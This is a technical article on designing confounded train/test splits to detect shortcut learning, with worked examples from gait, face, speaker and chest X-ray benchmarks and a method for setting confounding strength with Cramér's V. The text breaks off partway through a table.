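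The digit task started with 70,000 images of handwritten digits in ten background colours and ten foreground colours. The training set kept only the digits 0 to 4 on green and 5 to 9 on pink, and the test set kept only the reverse. Each set kept one background colour out of ten per digit, which left about a tenth of the images (5,970 of 60,000 for training and 1,003 of 10,000 for testing). The foreground colours varied freely within each digit, so only the background met condition 2.

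### Results from 2019 and 2020

Liang and colleagues compared standard training with their own method and several others. RevGrad is a form of domain-adversarial training, which cannot make features fully independent of the domain on such a split without losing training accuracy. CDRD and SE-GZSL combine features meant to be independent of the domain with synthetic examples of missing combinations.

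A follow-up paper, *Domain Agnostic Learning for Unbiased Authentication* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2020), used the same three splits but did not give its new method the domain labels. The method alternates between two steps. It first sorts the training examples into two hidden domains, using their features and how well each of two classifiers predicts their class. It then adjusts the features until every example fits both domains equally well.

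Each table entry gives top-1 accuracy (the share of test examples for which the correct class scores highest) followed by an error rate, both in per cent. The error rate is the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates when the model checks one identity at a time.

| Method | Domain labels | Phones | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (2019) | no | 3.56 / 28.21 | 11.07 / 42.10 | 20.96 / 26.70 |
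| RevGrad | yes | 0.38 / 32.38 | 10.96 / 31.18 | 21.68 / 24.45 |
| CDRD | yes | 46.05 / 20.26 | 16.47 / 39.90 | 33.49 / 35.79 |
| SE-GZSL | yes | 20.54 / 26.12 | 12.76 / 26.62 | 94.83 / 2.72 |
| Liang and colleagues' 2019 method | yes | 46.37 / 13.59 | 14.99 / 22.19 | 84.27 / 6.14 |
| Liang and colleagues' 2020 method | no | 35.49 / 16.04 | 22.31 / 22.74 | 60.63 / 13.26 |

SE-GZSL had by far the most uneven results, with 94.83% on digits, 20.54% on phones and 12.76% on faces. Liang and colleagues suspect that a background colour suits the method because it is simple and always looks the same. A phone system or a pair of glasses changes the data in more complicated ways. On faces, the 2020 method had a higher top-1 accuracy than any of the 2019 methods, although it had no domain labels. The networks were small (two convolutional layers for the images), so the results are useful for understanding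 the test but not for estimating what current face-recognition models can do.

The two measures sometimes give different rankings of the methods. On digits, CDRD had higher top-1 accuracy than standard training (33.49% against 20.96%), but its error rate was nine points worse. On faces, it had the highest top-1 accuracy of 2019, but its error rate was almost as high as standard training's.

This can happen because top-1 accuracy depends on how different people's scores for one recording rank, while the error rate depends on whether a person's score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If a recording of person 1 scores 0.3 for person 1 and 0.2 for everybody else, the top answer is right but the system rejects person 1. If it scores 0.6 for person 1 and 0.9 for person 11, the system accepts person 1 but the top answer is wrong. A system for unlocking a phone needs a low error rate.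 Top-1 accuracy is easier to interpret as a test for shortcuts, because the top-1 accuracy of a model that sorts people by domain is known.

### Why the score of a shortcut is zero

The shortcut that scored 0% in the toy example also scores 0% on Liang and colleagues' phone split. A model using it recognises the phone system, then chooses the best match among the people it saw on that system in training. For person 1 on an Android phone, it chooses among persons 7 to 15, so its answer is wrong however well it recognises gait.

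More generally, let T(d) be the set of people with training recordings from domain d. The model always answers with a member of T(d). Condition 1 guarantees that for every test pair (y, d), the correct person y is not in T(d), so the model's accuracy is exactly 0%. A model that guessed at random among all 29 people would average 3.4%.

One of the 2020 experiments came very close to this floor. Liang and colleagues removed the step that merges the hidden domains and had the model use the classifier for whichever domain it detected. On the digits, top-1 accuracy fell to 0.02% averaged over 20 runs, or roughly four correct predictions in 18,000, with about 900 test images per run. The same variant scored higher on faces (7.86%) and phones (4.06%), perhaps because the hidden domains it found there did not match the glasses and phone systems as closely.

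A score above zero does not necessarily mean that a method has learned to ignore the domain, because a model that has learned nothing can also score above zero. MCD, one of the rival methods in 2020, ended up giving every class the same probability on both image tasks. It scored 10.89% on the digits and 0.45% on the faces, about what guessing among 10 digits or 211 people would give. A method should therefore at least score better than guessing.

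The published accuracies do put an upper limit on how often a model narrowed its candidates by domain. Suppose it did so for a share s of the test examples and was right on a share a of the rest. Its accuracy is

A = (1 − s) · a.

Since a cannot exceed 1, s is at most 1 − A.

| Task | Guessing among all classes | Narrowing by domain | Standard training, 2019 / 2020 | Highest possible s (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
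| Phones | 3.4% | 0% | 3.56% / 3.79% | 96% |
| Faces | 0.5% | 0% | 11.07% / 11.49% | 89% |
| Digits | 10% | 0% | 20.96% / 20.88% | 79% |

There is no matching lower limit, because a is unknown. The 3.56% on the phones could come from a model that narrowed its candidates 95% of the time and was right on 71% of the remaining recordings, or from one that never narrowed them and recognised almost nobody on an unfamiliar phone.

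For the digits, the first kind of explanation is more plausible. SE-GZSL reached 94.83%, so the test images are readable. If standard training had reached the same accuracy whenever it did not narrow by colour, s would be about 78%. On the faces, the best top-1 accuracy was only 22.31%, so much of the difficulty may come from small networks, small images and the way glasses change appearance.

On the phones, standard training had an AUROC of 76.90%, averaged over the people, where guessing gives 50%. RevGrad had an AUROC of 75.88%, but its top-1 accuracy was 0.38%, far below guessing. Both methods' scores carried information about identity, but the highest score nearly always went to the wrong person. Using the phone system to narrow down the candidates would produce this pattern, as would a change of sensor that made most recordings look like those of a few particular people.

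As in the toy example, the wrong answers would help to separate these explanations. A model that guessed among all 29 people would name someone from T(d) for 9/29 (31%) of the Android test recordings and 20/29 (69%) of the iPhone ones, compared with 100% for a model that narrowed its guesses by phone system. Neither of Liang and colleagues' result tables includes this count.

### Weak points of the original set-up

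Both papers took a random 10% of the test set for validation. Those examples come from the swapped cells, so test data could guide the tuning.

The tables also lack a score for the same people in their training domain. The fall to 3.56% would be large if standard training recognised 95% of new recordings from the familiar phone, but if it recognised only 10%, the task would be too hard for that network even without a change of phone. The recordings held back in the procedure above provide this score, and the control model shows how well the same method can do when it is trained on recordings of everyone from both phones.

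Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Single Camera Training for Person Re-identification*, ran a control of this kind. The task was to find the same pedestrian in images from different surveillance cameras, with each camera as a domain. They trained networks on 5,993 images in which each person appeared in only one camera and, for comparison, on an equally large set in which people appeared in several. They measured rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the closest match is the right person.

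| Training objective | One camera per person | Several cameras per person |
|---|---|---|
| Classify each image by identity | 40.2% | 69.3% |
| Place images of the same person closer together than images of different people | 21.2% | 75.8% |

The objective that did better when each person appeared under several cameras did much worse when each appeared under only one. It learns from pairs of images that show the same person under different cameras, and the single-camera data contain no such pairs. A designer who had only the ordinary training set would have picked the wrong method for single-camera data. Such data are common because tracking software can follow people under one camera without anyone matching them across cameras, as *Camera-Invariant Meta-Learning Network for Single-Camera-Training Person Re-identification* (2024) points out.

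Twelve test subjects are also very few. The 2020 paper averaged 20 runs, and its figures for standard training were within half a point of the 2019 ones. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance in training but not the effect of which people are in the test set. Suppose accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 30 points. The mean over twelve people then has a standard error of 30/√12 = 8.7 points and a 95% interval of about ±19 points. With 211 people the interval would be about ±4 points. A comparison of two methods on the same people can be more precise than this, but a difference like 46.37% against 46.05% on the phones is still too small to show that either method is better.

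The designer can get more out of a small number of subjects by repeating the experiment with different divisions. There are 924 ways to choose which six of twelve people supply the iOS training data, and each division can be reversed by having the two groups exchange phones. Averaging over a division and its reverse cancels some of the effect of one group being easier to recognise, but it is not a substitute for testing more people.

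A phone's operating system is also a coarse domain, because it covers many phone models. If the participants carried their own phones, a network might have learned to identify them by handset during training. *FETA* (2022) found that a classifier could identify an iPhone's model from a swipe on its screen 44% of the time, against 11.1% by chance, and that authentication accuracy was overstated when users had different models. A network that told iPhone users apart by their handsets would learn little about gait, and it would fail on Android phones even if it never used the difference between iOS and Android. Lending everyone the same two handsets removes this cue.

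### Voices, shoes and clothes

Many recent benchmarks test people who were not in the training set. The system gets reference recordings of each new person, called *enrolment*, and must decide whether a later recording comes from the same person. The zero floor does not apply directly, because the test people are not training classes, but the designer can still arrange the comparisons so that the domain helps or misleads the system.

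*TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) does this for speakers of several languages. The table shows the equal error rate of the challenge's baseline system on its development data. The last column is calculated for a system that compares only the languages of the two recordings and orders tied pairs randomly.

| Pairs from the same speaker | Pairs from different speakers | Baseline | Language-only system |
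|---|---|---|---|
| same language | different languages | 0.88% | 0% |
| same language | same language | 2.97% | 50% |
| different languages | different languages | 1.79% | 50% |
| different languages | same language | 5.19% | 100% |

The error rate is nearly six times as high when language misleads the system as when it helps, and Farhadipour and colleagues conclude that the system relies on language. Part of that difference could arise because a person's voice changes between languages. The last two rows control for this, because the same-speaker pairs cross languages in both, and the error rate still rises from 1.79% to 5.19% when the different-speaker pairs share a language. However, the baseline is much closer to a system that ignores language than to one that uses only language. Its training speakers were multilingual, so its training data were less confounded than those in Liang and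 colleagues' splits.

In *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, Buitrago and Hernando (2026) used training data in which no speaker appeared in more than one language, as condition 2 requires. They measured the ratio of a system's gain from extra training data in another language to its gain from the same amount of data in the test language. If language made no difference, this ratio would always be 1. The usual tests have different speakers in each language, which mixes differences between languages with differences between people, so they repeated the tests with bilingual speakers.

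| Language pair | Bilingual speakers | Distance from a ratio of 1, usual test | Distance, bilingual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–Catalan | 300 | 0.801 | 0.575 |
| Spanish–Basque | 64 | 1.411 | 1.552 |
| Spanish–Portuguese | 40 | 2.154 | 1.469 |
| Spanish–Galician | 21 | 0.511 | 0.309 |

For three of the four pairs, part of the apparent effect of language disappeared when the speakers were the same. This is a good reason to require test subjects with recordings from both domains, even when a larger test with different people would be easier to assemble.

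Footwear is a domain that people rarely share. Larracy and Scheme (2026), in *On the Learnability of Footwear Robustness*, point out that some users may wear winter boots and others high heels, so a footstep recognition system gets little chance to learn how one kind of shoe affects different people. They used pressure recordings of 150 people who had each walked barefoot, in a standard pair of trainers and in two pairs of their own shoes. In each of three rounds, they trained on 90 people, validated on 10 and tested on the other 50. Each test subject enrolled with five barefoot strides. Rank-1 accuracy was 95.9% for further barefoot strides, 83.4% in the standard shoes and 65.2% in people's own shoes.

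Because everyone enrolled barefoot, footwear could not help the system tell the enrolled people apart. The falling accuracy shows that shoes change footsteps, but it is not evidence of a shortcut. A designer could build a confounded test from the same data by enrolling half the people barefoot and half in the standard shoes, then swapping the footwear for testing. A system that matched people by footwear would confuse people in one half with people in the other.

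Larracy and Scheme also measured how much it helps to record a few people in a shared domain. In their initial training data, all 90 people had walked barefoot and in one pair of their own shoes. Adding recordings of two of these people in the standard shoes raised rank-1 accuracy for new people in those shoes by 5.2 points, and adding ten people raised it by almost 12 points. Adding all 90 also improved accuracy for every category of people's own shoes.

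Researchers who match pedestrians across cameras face a similar problem with clothes. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (2025) uses videos of 226 people, each in two to five outfits. Its clothes-changing test removes recordings of the person in the same outfit, so the system has to match them across outfits. InsightFace, the best method on the ordinary test, was no longer the best on this one. *MINER* (2026) reports that seven methods have reached 100% rank-1 accuracy on another collection when people keep the same clothes, so that test can no longer distinguish between them. Removing same-outfit matches stops clothes from helping the system, but it does not ensure that clothes mislead it. For that, the designer would have to add strangers wearing the same outfit as the person in the search image.

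Some methods fill the missing cells with synthetic recordings. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) used a voice-cloning model to produce ten utterances in each of ten languages from each of 3,495 recordings, 349,500 in all. On a fully confounded split, this would supply imitations of the combinations that the designer left out. How well it worked would depend on what the cloning model had already learned about how voices carry over from one language to another, so the rules need to cover generators as well as pretrained recognition models.

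## Building a partly confounded split of a chosen strength

The designer of a partly confounded split has to choose how strongly class and domain are linked. This requires a measure of the link and enough data in the rarest combinations of class and domain to vary its strength.

### Measuring the link

Cramér's V compares the number of examples in each cell with the number expected if class and domain were independent. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, a study of tissue images from different hospitals, define it as

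V = √( χ² / (M · min(|Y| − 1, |H| − 1)) ), where χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Here M is the number of training examples, |Y| the number of classes and |H| the number of domains. The sum runs over all cells. O is the number of examples in a cell, and E is the expected number, which is the class total times the domain total divided by M.

With two equal classes and two equal domains, the formula becomes very simple. Let p be the aligned share. Each aligned cell then holds Mp/2 examples, each conflicting cell holds M(1 − p)/2, and E is M/4 everywhere. Every cell differs from its expected count by M(2p − 1)/4, so χ² = M(2p − 1)² and

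V = 2p − 1, for p of at least one half.

To reach a chosen V, the designer sets p = (1 + V)/2. With 400 training examples, that gives these cells:

| V | Aligned share | Each aligned cell | Each conflicting cell | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 200 | 0 | 400 |

A split with 95% aligned examples therefore has a V of 0.90. Papers often call such a split "0.95 correlated", so publishing the cell counts is safest. V also has no sign, so a reversed test set with 10% aligned examples has the same V, 0.80, as a training set with 90%.

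Many benchmarks have ten classes, each with its own domain. If there are k equal classes and the conflicting examples are spread evenly over the other domains, the rule becomes

V = |kp − 1| / (k − 1).

With ten classes, class and domain are independent when 10% of the examples are aligned, since a tenth would match by chance. When half the examples are aligned, V is 0.44.

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, recommends reading V together with the table of counts and avoiding very small expected counts, which can make V large by chance. If 100 examples are spread over ten classes and ten domains so that E is 1 in every cell, χ² will be around 81 by chance even when class and domain are independent. This gives a V of about √(81 / (100 × 9)) = 0.30.

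### Keeping the training set the same size

If the training set shrinks as the link gets stronger, a change in accuracy could come from either or both. Carretero and colleagues therefore keep the number of training images fixed as they raise V from 0 to 1, and they always test at V = 0. They acknowledge that this restricts the images they can use.

The restriction comes from the smallest cells. At V = 0, every cell has to supply a quarter of the training set. At V = 1, each aligned cell has to supply half. A series that runs from 0 to 1 with M examples at each step therefore needs

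M ≤ 4 × (smaller conflicting cell) and M ≤ 2 × (smaller aligned cell).

Take an invented collection of cat and dog photographs, some indoors and some outdoors. The designer first sets aside 40 photographs from each cell for an uncorrelated test set, which leaves the following for training:

| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 500 | 160 |
| Dogs | 240 | 300 |

The designer can link cats with indoors and dogs with outdoors, or the other way round.

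| Aligned cells | Limit from conflicting cells (V = 0) | Limit from aligned cells (V = 1) | Largest M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 4 × 160 = 640 | 2 × 300 = 600 | 600 |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 4 × 300 = 1,200 | 2 × 160 = 320 | 320 |

The first choice allows almost twice as many training examples, because the scarce outdoor cats never have to fill half the set. With the second choice, stopping at V = 0.5 would raise the cap from 320 to 426 examples, because each aligned cell would then supply at most 37.5% of the training set. The cap would be 424 if every cell had to hold a whole number of examples at every step.

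The choice also depends on the pretrained model, which may already associate cats with sofas. If it does, the first option reinforces that association and the second works against it. A designer with enough data can test both options at 320 examples and compare the results.

Copying the scarce photographs would make up the required numbers without adding any new cats. To measure how much this matters, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021, *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*) trained networks on coloured digits and on distorted photographs. They separately varied the number of different conflicting images and how often the network saw one. The table gives percentage accuracy on test sets without the training link.

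| Conflicting share of the available images | Conflicting share of each training batch | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 83.8 | 47.0 |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0 | 36.7 |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2 | 33.1 |
| 1% | 1% | 49.9 | 24.0 |

Training on a few images from the larger pool worked better than drawing half of the training images from the smaller pool. A description of a split should therefore give the number of distinct conflicting examples as well as the percentage. Five per cent is 20 examples in a dataset of 400 but 2,750 in a dataset of 55,000, and a method may cope with one number and not the other.

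Splits with weak links may not separate the methods being compared. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods for reducing shortcut learning on test sets where the link is reversed. The methods tended to bring little benefit when the training link was moderate. At 95%, most raised AUROC by roughly 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the differences between methods became more pronounced. The methods separated at a weaker link when the confounder was sex in chest X-rays than when it was artificial.

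Some methods learn from two training sets, each with its own confounding strength. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies strong models trained on a weaker model's labels. In their analysis, the strong model's advantage over its teacher tends to shrink as the difference grows between the share of minority examples in the teacher's data and the share in the student's data. A designer who reports only one of these shares omits a factor that affects the result.

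### The standard sets at a glance

Most published results come from a small number of ready-made sets, which differ in more than strength.

| Set | Class | Linked attribute | Training link | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | pasted background | 95% aligned in each class | uncorrelated |
| CelebA hair colour | blond or not | gender | natural, few blond men | natural proportions |
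| Coloured digits | ten digits | ten colours | 95–99.5% aligned | mostly uncorrelated |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ten kinds of object | ten distortions | 95–99.5% aligned | mostly uncorrelated |
| Two-environment Colored MNIST | low or high digit | two colours | two strengths, noisy labels | reversed |
| Biased FFHQ | young or old | gender | 99.5% aligned | conflicting only |
| IMDB faces | gender or age | the other of the two | complete | reversed twin and a natural mix |
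| Spawrious, one-to-one | four dog breeds | one background per breed | 97% and 87% | new combinations |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | four dog breeds | two backgrounds per pair of breeds | complete between pairs | reversed |

### Pasted backgrounds and natural links

Waterbirds is the clearest example of an attribute that the designer controls. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The smallest cell, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Those 56 are 5% of the waterbirds, so there are about 1,120 waterbirds in total, which is enough to work out the approximate sizes of the other cells.

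| | Water | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,064 | 56 | about 1,120 |
| Landbirds | about 184 | about 3,491 | about 3,675 |

For a table with two rows and two columns, V is the difference between the products of the two diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of all four totals:

V = (1,064 × 3,491 − 56 × 184) / √(1,120 × 3,675 × 1,248 × 3,547) ≈ 0.87.

The simple rule would have given a V of 0.90, but it assumes equal classes, and here there are more than three landbirds for every waterbird. The imbalance also makes the link stronger for land backgrounds, about 98% of which have a landbird, than for water backgrounds, only 85% of which have a waterbird. A designer who wanted to study the link alone could use 1,120 birds of each class, with 56 of each on the unusual background. That would bring V to 0.90 and leave 2,240 images. Class balance matters in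 practice, since *Spawrious* cites work by Idrissi and colleagues in which simply balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty of both Waterbirds and CelebA.

Sagawa and colleagues could paste any bird onto any background, so they put half of each class on each background in the validation and test sets. The classes still differ in size there, but V is 0. The rare combinations also have enough test images for a usable estimate, which a random split would not have provided.

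The CelebA photographs had to be used as they were. The class is hair colour, blond or dark, and the linked attribute is gender. The official training set has 162,770 images, of which only 1,387 show blond men. This natural link is mostly one-sided, because being a man is strong evidence against being blond, while being a woman is only weak evidence for it.

V can look small in such a case. Suppose 15% of the people in a collection are blond, 95% of the blond people are women, and the people who are not blond are half women and half men. V is only 0.32, although blond men make up less than 1% of the collection. A designer who judged the split by V alone would miss how rare this difficult cell is.

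The size cap is severe here too. If blond men are a conflicting cell, a series that includes V = 0 can use at most 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 training images, about 3% of the collection. With equal classes and a fixed aligned share of 95%, the same cell would allow up to 55,480 images.

Papers that report results on "CelebA" do not all use the same split. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set subsampled so that hair colour and gender are correlated at 0.95, while Sagawa and colleagues used the official training set. Vitry and colleagues' test set has 180 blond men and 9,767 women who are not blond. If a model classifies half of the blond men correctly, the standard error of its accuracy on that group is √(0.25/180), or 3.7 percentage points, so two models can differ by several points on blond men by chance alone.

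### Coloured digits and distorted photographs

Artificial attributes let researchers vary the number of conflicting examples widely. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own colour. They also gave each of the ten object classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its own distortion, such as blur or noise. They made versions with 95%, 98%, 99% and 99.5% aligned examples. If the conflicting examples are spread evenly, V runs from 0.944 to 0.994, so the percentages are more informative than V in this range.

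The numbers behind the percentages are small. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks*, list them for their own versions:

| Stated conflicting share | Digits, aligned + conflicting | Photographs, aligned + conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 54,751 + 249 | 44,832 + 228 |
| 1% | 54,509 + 491 | 44,527 + 442 |
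| 2% | 54,014 + 986 | 44,145 + 887 |
| 5% | 52,551 + 2,449 | 42,820 + 2,242 |

The 0.5% version has 249 conflicting digits spread over ten classes with nine wrong colours each, or fewer than three images per combination on average. These digits make up only 0.45% of the total. All four digit versions fall short of the stated share by about a tenth, whereas the photographs match it closely. A likely explanation is that the program gave the stated share of digits a random colour out of all ten, so about a tenth of them got their usual colour back. A designer can avoid this by drawing only from the other nine colours, and can detect it by counting the images in each combination of class and colour afterwards.

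*Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2022) extended the series down to 0.1%. The table compares the percentage accuracy of standard training on coloured digits in three papers, using test sets that lack the training set's link between colour and label.

| Conflicting share in training | Nam and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
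| 0.1% | – | – | 20.4 |
| 0.2% | – | – | 26.4 |
| 0.5% | 35.3 | 35.2 | 42.9 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 52.1 | 59.2 |
| 2% | 62.3 | 65.9 | 72.5 |
| 5% | 77.6 | 82.2 | 85.7 |

In all three papers, accuracy rises steeply with the first few hundred conflicting examples. But at the same stated share of conflicting examples, accuracy with standard training differs by up to ten percentage points between papers. Differences in colours, networks and training details could all contribute. A new method therefore needs a standard-training baseline run on the same build of the data, rather than one copied from another paper.

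It also matters which variable is the class and which is the attribute. Nam and colleagues used images with a 99% link between digit and colour, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour. On uncorrelated data, the digit network was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% after training without the link. The colour network scored 99.97%, almost the same as without the link.

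Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, controlled the strength through the variance of the colours instead. They gave each digit class a mean colour and drew the colour of every training image from a normal distribution around it. Raising the variance from 0.02 to 0.05 made the colours of different classes overlap more, so colour became a less reliable cue for every image. This design has no separate set of conflicting examples, so neither an aligned share nor a V based on the mean colours would describe its strength.

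#### What an "unbiased" test set contains

Nam and colleagues test on an uncorrelated set, which has the same number of images for every combination of digit and colour. They also report a score on the conflicting images alone. With ten colours, aligned images are a tenth of the uncorrelated set, so the two scores are close. In the 99.5% version, standard training scored 35.3% on the uncorrelated set and 28.2% on the conflicting images. Recognising every aligned digit would have given 0.9 × 28.2 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 35.4% on the uncorrelated set, so the network must have recognised practically all of them.

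Other papers use "unbiased" differently. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) describes its unbiased test set for coloured digits as half aligned and half conflicting, and uses the same term for conflicting-only sets elsewhere. The table shows what a model that uses only the attribute would score on each test set if conflicting examples were spread evenly over the other domains.

| Test set | Ten classes: V | Ten classes: score | Two classes: V | Two classes: score |
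|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination equally common | 0 | 10% | 0 | 50% |
| Half aligned, half conflicting | 0.44 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Conflicting only | 0.11 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

With two classes, the balanced and half-and-half sets are the same. With ten, the half-and-half set still has a considerable correlation in the same direction as the training set, and the shortcut's accuracy is 40 percentage points higher on it than on the balanced set. A conflicting-only set completely reverses the correlation with two classes, but has nearly no correlation with ten.

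### Two environments and noisy labels

On the coloured digits above, a model that recognises shapes perfectly can be right every time. The two-environment version of Colored MNIST prevents this with *label noise*, meaning that some labels are deliberately wrong. The task has two classes, low and high digits, and two colours.

Suppose label noise makes a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour agrees with the given label for 90% of the images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. V is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two training environments, and 0.8 in the test environment, where the association is reversed.

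| Model uses | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Combining colour and shape doesn't help if their errors are independent. When the two disagree in the second environment, colour is right in 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of all images and shape in 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%, so colour is still the better guess. Standard training therefore favours colour even with unlimited data. A model that ignores colour gets a lower training score here, whereas in the noise-free sets it could fit the training data perfectly.

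Only the difference between the environments shows that colour is unreliable. A method that receives the pooled images without environment labels cannot use that difference, so the designer has to decide whether to provide the labels.

### Faces sorted by age and gender

Biased FFHQ combines a natural attribute with very few conflicting examples. The class is age, and Lee and colleagues selected photographs from a large face collection so that most of the women were young (10 to 29) and most of the men old (40 to 59). Hong and colleagues count 19,104 aligned training images and 96 conflicting ones (0.5% of the total).

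Only those 96 labels would change if the class were gender instead, so the set is almost as ambiguous as the diagonal dataset of the two hospitals. Papers that use the set should state the class explicitly, especially since Hong and colleagues describe the task in one place as telling men from women.

Lee and colleagues test only on the conflicting images, which show young men and old women. They argue that aligned images would make up half of an uncorrelated test set and inflate the score, because a model that relies on gender gets them right. Standard training reached 56.9%, well above the 0% of a model that relies only on gender but not far above guessing.

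Kim and colleagues used IMDB photographs of film and television celebrities to build a training set and its *reversed twin*, a second training set with the opposite link. They first removed images whose age and gender labels disagreed with the estimates of pretrained networks. The first set, EB1, has 36,004 images of women under 30 and men aged 40 or over. The second, EB2, has 16,800 images of men under 30 and women aged 40 or over. Age and gender are fully confounded in both sets, and each set can serve as the reversed test set for the other. A further 13,129 images from the same age ranges form a common test set.

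| Standard training to recognise gender | Reversed twin | Common test set |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on EB1 | 59.9% | 84.4% |
| Trained on EB2 | 57.8% | 69.8% |

The scores on the reversed twins are almost the same, but those on the common test differ by nearly 15 points. The make-up of the common test probably explains most of this gap. EB1 accounts for 68% of the images in the two training sets. If the common test has the same mix, a model that judged gender by age alone would score 68% on it after training on EB1 and 32% after training on EB2. The EB1 model would then have an advantage on this test even if it had learned no more about gender. Using equal numbers of test images from all four cells would have avoided the problem, and cutting EB1 down to 16,800 images would also have removed the difference in training size.

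### One background per breed, or two per pair

Spawrious uses a text-to-image model to generate images of bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis on six backgrounds. A captioning model helped filter out images that did not show a dog. Each combination of breed and background in a dataset has 3,168 images.

In the *one-to-one* design, each breed has its own main background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The rest of its images show a background common to all four breeds. In the easy version, for example, bulldogs usually appear in the desert and Labradors on dirt, but a few dogs of every breed appear on a beach. V equals the square root of the main background's share, so it is 0.98 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second.

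The beach images show bulldogs outside the desert, but unlike the conflicting examples in Waterbirds, they do not put a class on another class's usual background. Bulldogs appear on the dirt background used for Labradors only in the test, where the two breeds exchange backgrounds, as do dachshunds and corgis. The medium version is less consistent because its test corgis stand in snow, which never appears in its training set. Errors on them may come from the unfamiliar background rather than a shortcut.

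The *many-to-many* design links pairs of breeds with pairs of backgrounds. In its easy version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt and in the jungle, and Labradors and corgis only in snow and on the beach. The test swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs of breeds. Over both environments together, the background narrows the possible breeds from four to two, just as the phone system narrowed twenty people to ten. V is 1 if the designer counts pairs of breeds against pairs of backgrounds, but 0.58 if the designer counts single breeds against single backgrounds.

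The three difficulty levels of each design have the same percentages and differ only in which breeds go with which backgrounds. *Spawrious* offers no theory for the levels, which come from trying out combinations and looking at how well standard training did. The accuracy of a small pretrained network, ResNet-18, after standard training was:

| Design | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% |
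| Many-to-many | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |

In the many-to-many design, accuracy fell by 25 points while V over the pooled training data stayed the same, so two splits with equal V can differ greatly in difficulty. To isolate the effect of strength, a designer therefore has to keep the same classes and backgrounds at every step.

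## Raising the link between diagnosis and hospital step by step

A low score on a single confounded split may only mean that the task is hard or the network is weak. To isolate the effect of the link between diagnosis and hospital, a designer can train the same model separately on several training sets with the same number of images, raising Cramér's V between the two variables from one set to the next, and test every version on the same uncorrelated data. The version trained at V = 0 is the baseline, because anything that makes the task hard in general lowers its score too.

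With two equally common classes, guessing scores 50%, so a model that scores 85% after training at V = 0 and 60% after training at V = 1 has lost 25 of the 35 points it had above guessing.

Raising V also reduces the number of sick patients from hospital South in the training set. Out of 400 images, 100 show such patients at V = 0 and none do at V = 1. The model might then miss the disease in South's patients because it looks different on South's scanner, even if the model never uses the hospital as a clue. To measure this effect, the designer can run a control that trains on 200 sick and 200 healthy patients from North alone and tests on patients from South. That training set contains no link between diagnosis and hospital, so any drop in performance comes from the unfamiliar hospital.

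### Chest X-rays with unequal pneumonia rates

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of the design, based on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

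A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined score was higher because many pairs of a sick and a healthy patient came from different hospitals, and the network could rank those pairs by hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

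A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

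They then built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. In every cohort, exactly 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. The second and third columns below are calculated from the pneumonia rates, and the last two give the networks' AUROC.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | V | Ranking by hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
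|---|---|---|---|---|
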